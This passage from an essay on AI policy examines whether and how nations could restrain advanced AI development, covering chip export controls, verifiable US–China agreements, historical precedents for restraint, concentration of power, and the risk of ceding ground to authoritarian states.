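t = h × log₂(1/f).

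The estimate has a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. The table also includes four months, in case AI doubles the speed of research.

| Rival's share of the leader's computing power | h = 4 months | h = 5 months | h = 8 months | h = 14 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13 months | 17 months | 27 months | 47 months |
| 1% | 27 months | 33 months | 53 months | 93 months |

If the computing power needed to match the leader halves every eight months, a rival with a tenth of the leader's computing power needs a little over two years to catch up, and one with a hundredth needs about four and a half. Either is long enough for Amodei's year or two. The four-month halving time in the table is a real possibility, given METR's finding that AI has nearly doubled the pace at Anthropic. But Carlsmith expects methods to improve more slowly during a pause, because researchers need computing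 power for their experiments.

The controls also give China a reason to make its own chips. The essay *High Stakes for Nations in the Great AI Race* says they have pushed Huawei and other Chinese companies to invest heavily in substitutes. If these substitutes succeeded while America still depended on factories in Taiwan, a blockade or war there would hurt America more than China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that Chinese buyers were ordering few H200s while trying to develop their own chips, and were probably "many years behind". If he is right, the controls could last long enough to matter.

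Chip controls slow other countries' AI development, so they could protect restraint much as the sea around Japan did. But they are not restraint by themselves, and a country that used the extra time to build more powerful models faster would have a longer lead but no safer technology.

### An agreement that inspectors could check

An agreement between the United States and China would remove each country's need for a lead over the other. Each would accept limits on large training runs and let inspectors see its chips and data centres. In the game above, each would then be much more than 69% sure that the other was going slow.

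Inspectors could count data centres but would find it hard to detect a few dozen researchers improving algorithms in secret. Carlsmith compares the problem to the Soviet biological weapons programme. To be highly confident that nobody anywhere was running an illicit project, governments would need surveillance that he finds frightening. It would be easier to plan for some cheating and lower the limit on computing power as methods improved.

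Approving new models would be harder still. Within one country, a company can show a neutral regulator how its model works. An international body would need Chinese and American staff, and each government would assume that anything it disclosed to them would reach the other. Leaked methods could then speed up any hidden project and shorten the pause. Countries could share their methods openly, but the leading country would give away its advantage. They could also agree to a complete halt with no approvals, but Carlsmith thinks fewer governments would accept one.

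If a country threw the inspectors out, the others would need some way to respond. Carlsmith suggests that governments might deliberately build approved data centres where an attack could destroy them. This resembles the way stocks of poison gas helped deter gas attacks in the Second World War, but it carries a risk of war between nuclear powers.

The two governments' agreements so far are much more limited. They have set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. At Shenzhen, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should take part in any major military decision involving AI, but according to TechRadar neither government has explained how anyone would check this.

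Writers also disagree about whether countries need an agreement before they slow AI development. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026), a survey of verification methods for general readers, argues that a slowdown by one country alone doesn't work. ChinaTalk argues that the US could slow down to some extent on its own.

Carlsmith guesses that a large coalition could be reasonably confident for at least a few years that nobody was building an AI capable of ending the world. He doubts it could stay confident for decades, given improving methods, changes of government and the number of possible cheats. Even a few years would be several times what a company could get from its own lead.

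### What helped past restraint

Maas's 2022 essay for Verfassungsblog names three things that seem to have made it easier for one country or organisation to give up a technology:

- development took a long time, with an uncertain payoff and nothing profitable to sell along the way;
- a single institution controlled the technology;
- the public disliked it.

He judged all three to be absent or weaker in AI, and added that AI lacks many of the features that made joint bans on weapons possible.

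Profit has become a bigger obstacle to restraint in AI since he wrote. Sweden's government could let its atomic bomb programme lapse without losing any income, because a half-built bomb earns nothing. AI companies sell every generation of their models, and Anthropic's sale of shares in November was the largest in history. Investors would lose money quickly if development stopped.

Several American companies and a growing number of Chinese ones can now train advanced AI models, so no single decision could stop the work. By contrast, de Klerk could dismantle South Africa's nuclear bombs because one government owned them all.

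Public opinion has moved the other way. In an AP-NORC poll from early October, quoted by josefely, 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast and 8% said it was developing too slowly. This gives politicians a reason to act that they lacked in 2022, though it doesn't guarantee a law, since people can dislike the speed of AI and still use it every day.

Maas also thinks choices about hardware can steer research without banning anything. Earlier computers suited other approaches to AI, which may have delayed neural networks, the basis of today's models, by decades. This was an accident, but it suggests that controlling chips could affect which approaches researchers try as well as how fast they progress.

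### Restraint in approved hands

Any system for deciding who may build advanced AI gives power to whoever decides. The shogunate's gun licences helped keep the peace, but they also protected the Tokugawa family, which issued them and kept its own arsenals.

This is close to Carlsmith's main worry about restraint. He worries less about ordinary domestic regulation, because a regulator that approves models doesn't own them. The danger grows when governments merge AI development into a single project, or when one country uses military superiority to stop the others. No neutral body exists internationally, so the country enforcing the rules would probably also hold the most powerful AI, which would put it in the shogunate's position with much better weapons.

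Critics of Amodei see the same danger on a smaller scale. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed to slow it, and that the industry shouldn't regulate itself. Amodei's proposals partly answer Karpf, since officials could overrule the companies. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, complains that Amodei has no plan for controlling those officials, and that rules only rich companies can afford to follow would shut out newcomers. The objection is fair, though Le Pogam runs such a newcomer himself.

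Carlsmith suggests dividing oversight among several independent bodies, giving the rules an expiry date and publishing how officials use them. The shogunate did none of this. He also points out that unrestrained development concentrates power too, in whichever company or government builds advanced AI first. Even a government that doubts AI will escape human control might support a slowdown, because it could give other countries time to protect themselves from the winner.

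### Ceding ground to authoritarian states

The most serious objection to restraint is that democracies would hold back more than dictatorships. A law might slow American companies but not Chinese ones, a pause would give China time to catch up, and shared safety reviews could reveal methods it lacks. If advanced AI gives its owner lasting military and economic dominance, the result might be a permanent dictatorship. Interior Secretary Doug Burgum says that America "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race," in a clip played on Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026). Amodei gives the same danger as a reason to reject a pause, and Carlsmith thinks AI safety advocates have been too reluctant to take it seriously.

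The game shows how much depends on it. The shared order's value of 0.65 is halfway between your victory and your rival's. If it always lies halfway and the rival's victory is worth v, going slow beats rushing against a slow rival only when

0.9 × (1 + v)/2 > 0.5,

which means v must be above about 0.11. Someone who thinks that life under a permanent dictatorship is barely better than extinction should therefore rush even if China is going slow. To change their mind, one would have to show that the shared order would be closer to their own than to China's, or that waiting would cut the risk of extinction below 10%.

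The argument is weaker when used against every kind of slowdown. According to InfoCom, Trump has cited the danger of China catching up as grounds for lighter rules. But Bessent says in a clip on the Brookings podcast that China is "trailing substantially". If so, America has some room for caution. Mowshowitz thinks the lead is larger than Amodei thinks it is, and that it leaves room for reasonable precautions. A 90-day wait would use up much less of the lead than a five-year moratorium.

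Racing might not be the best response to a rival who races. In one of Grace's models, the rival puts everything into speed but still gets half the value of your safety work. If you work only on safety, you have no chance of finishing first. This is still your best choice if there is a 7% chance that unsafe AI causes a catastrophe and a small chance that the rival misuses safe AI, because making the rival's AI safer is worth more than an even chance of winning with little safety. The result depends on the rival being able and willing to use your research, and on its victory being tolerable.

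Grace also considers the race from China's position. If fear of China is all that stops America from slowing down, China could propose that both countries slow down and expect America to accept.
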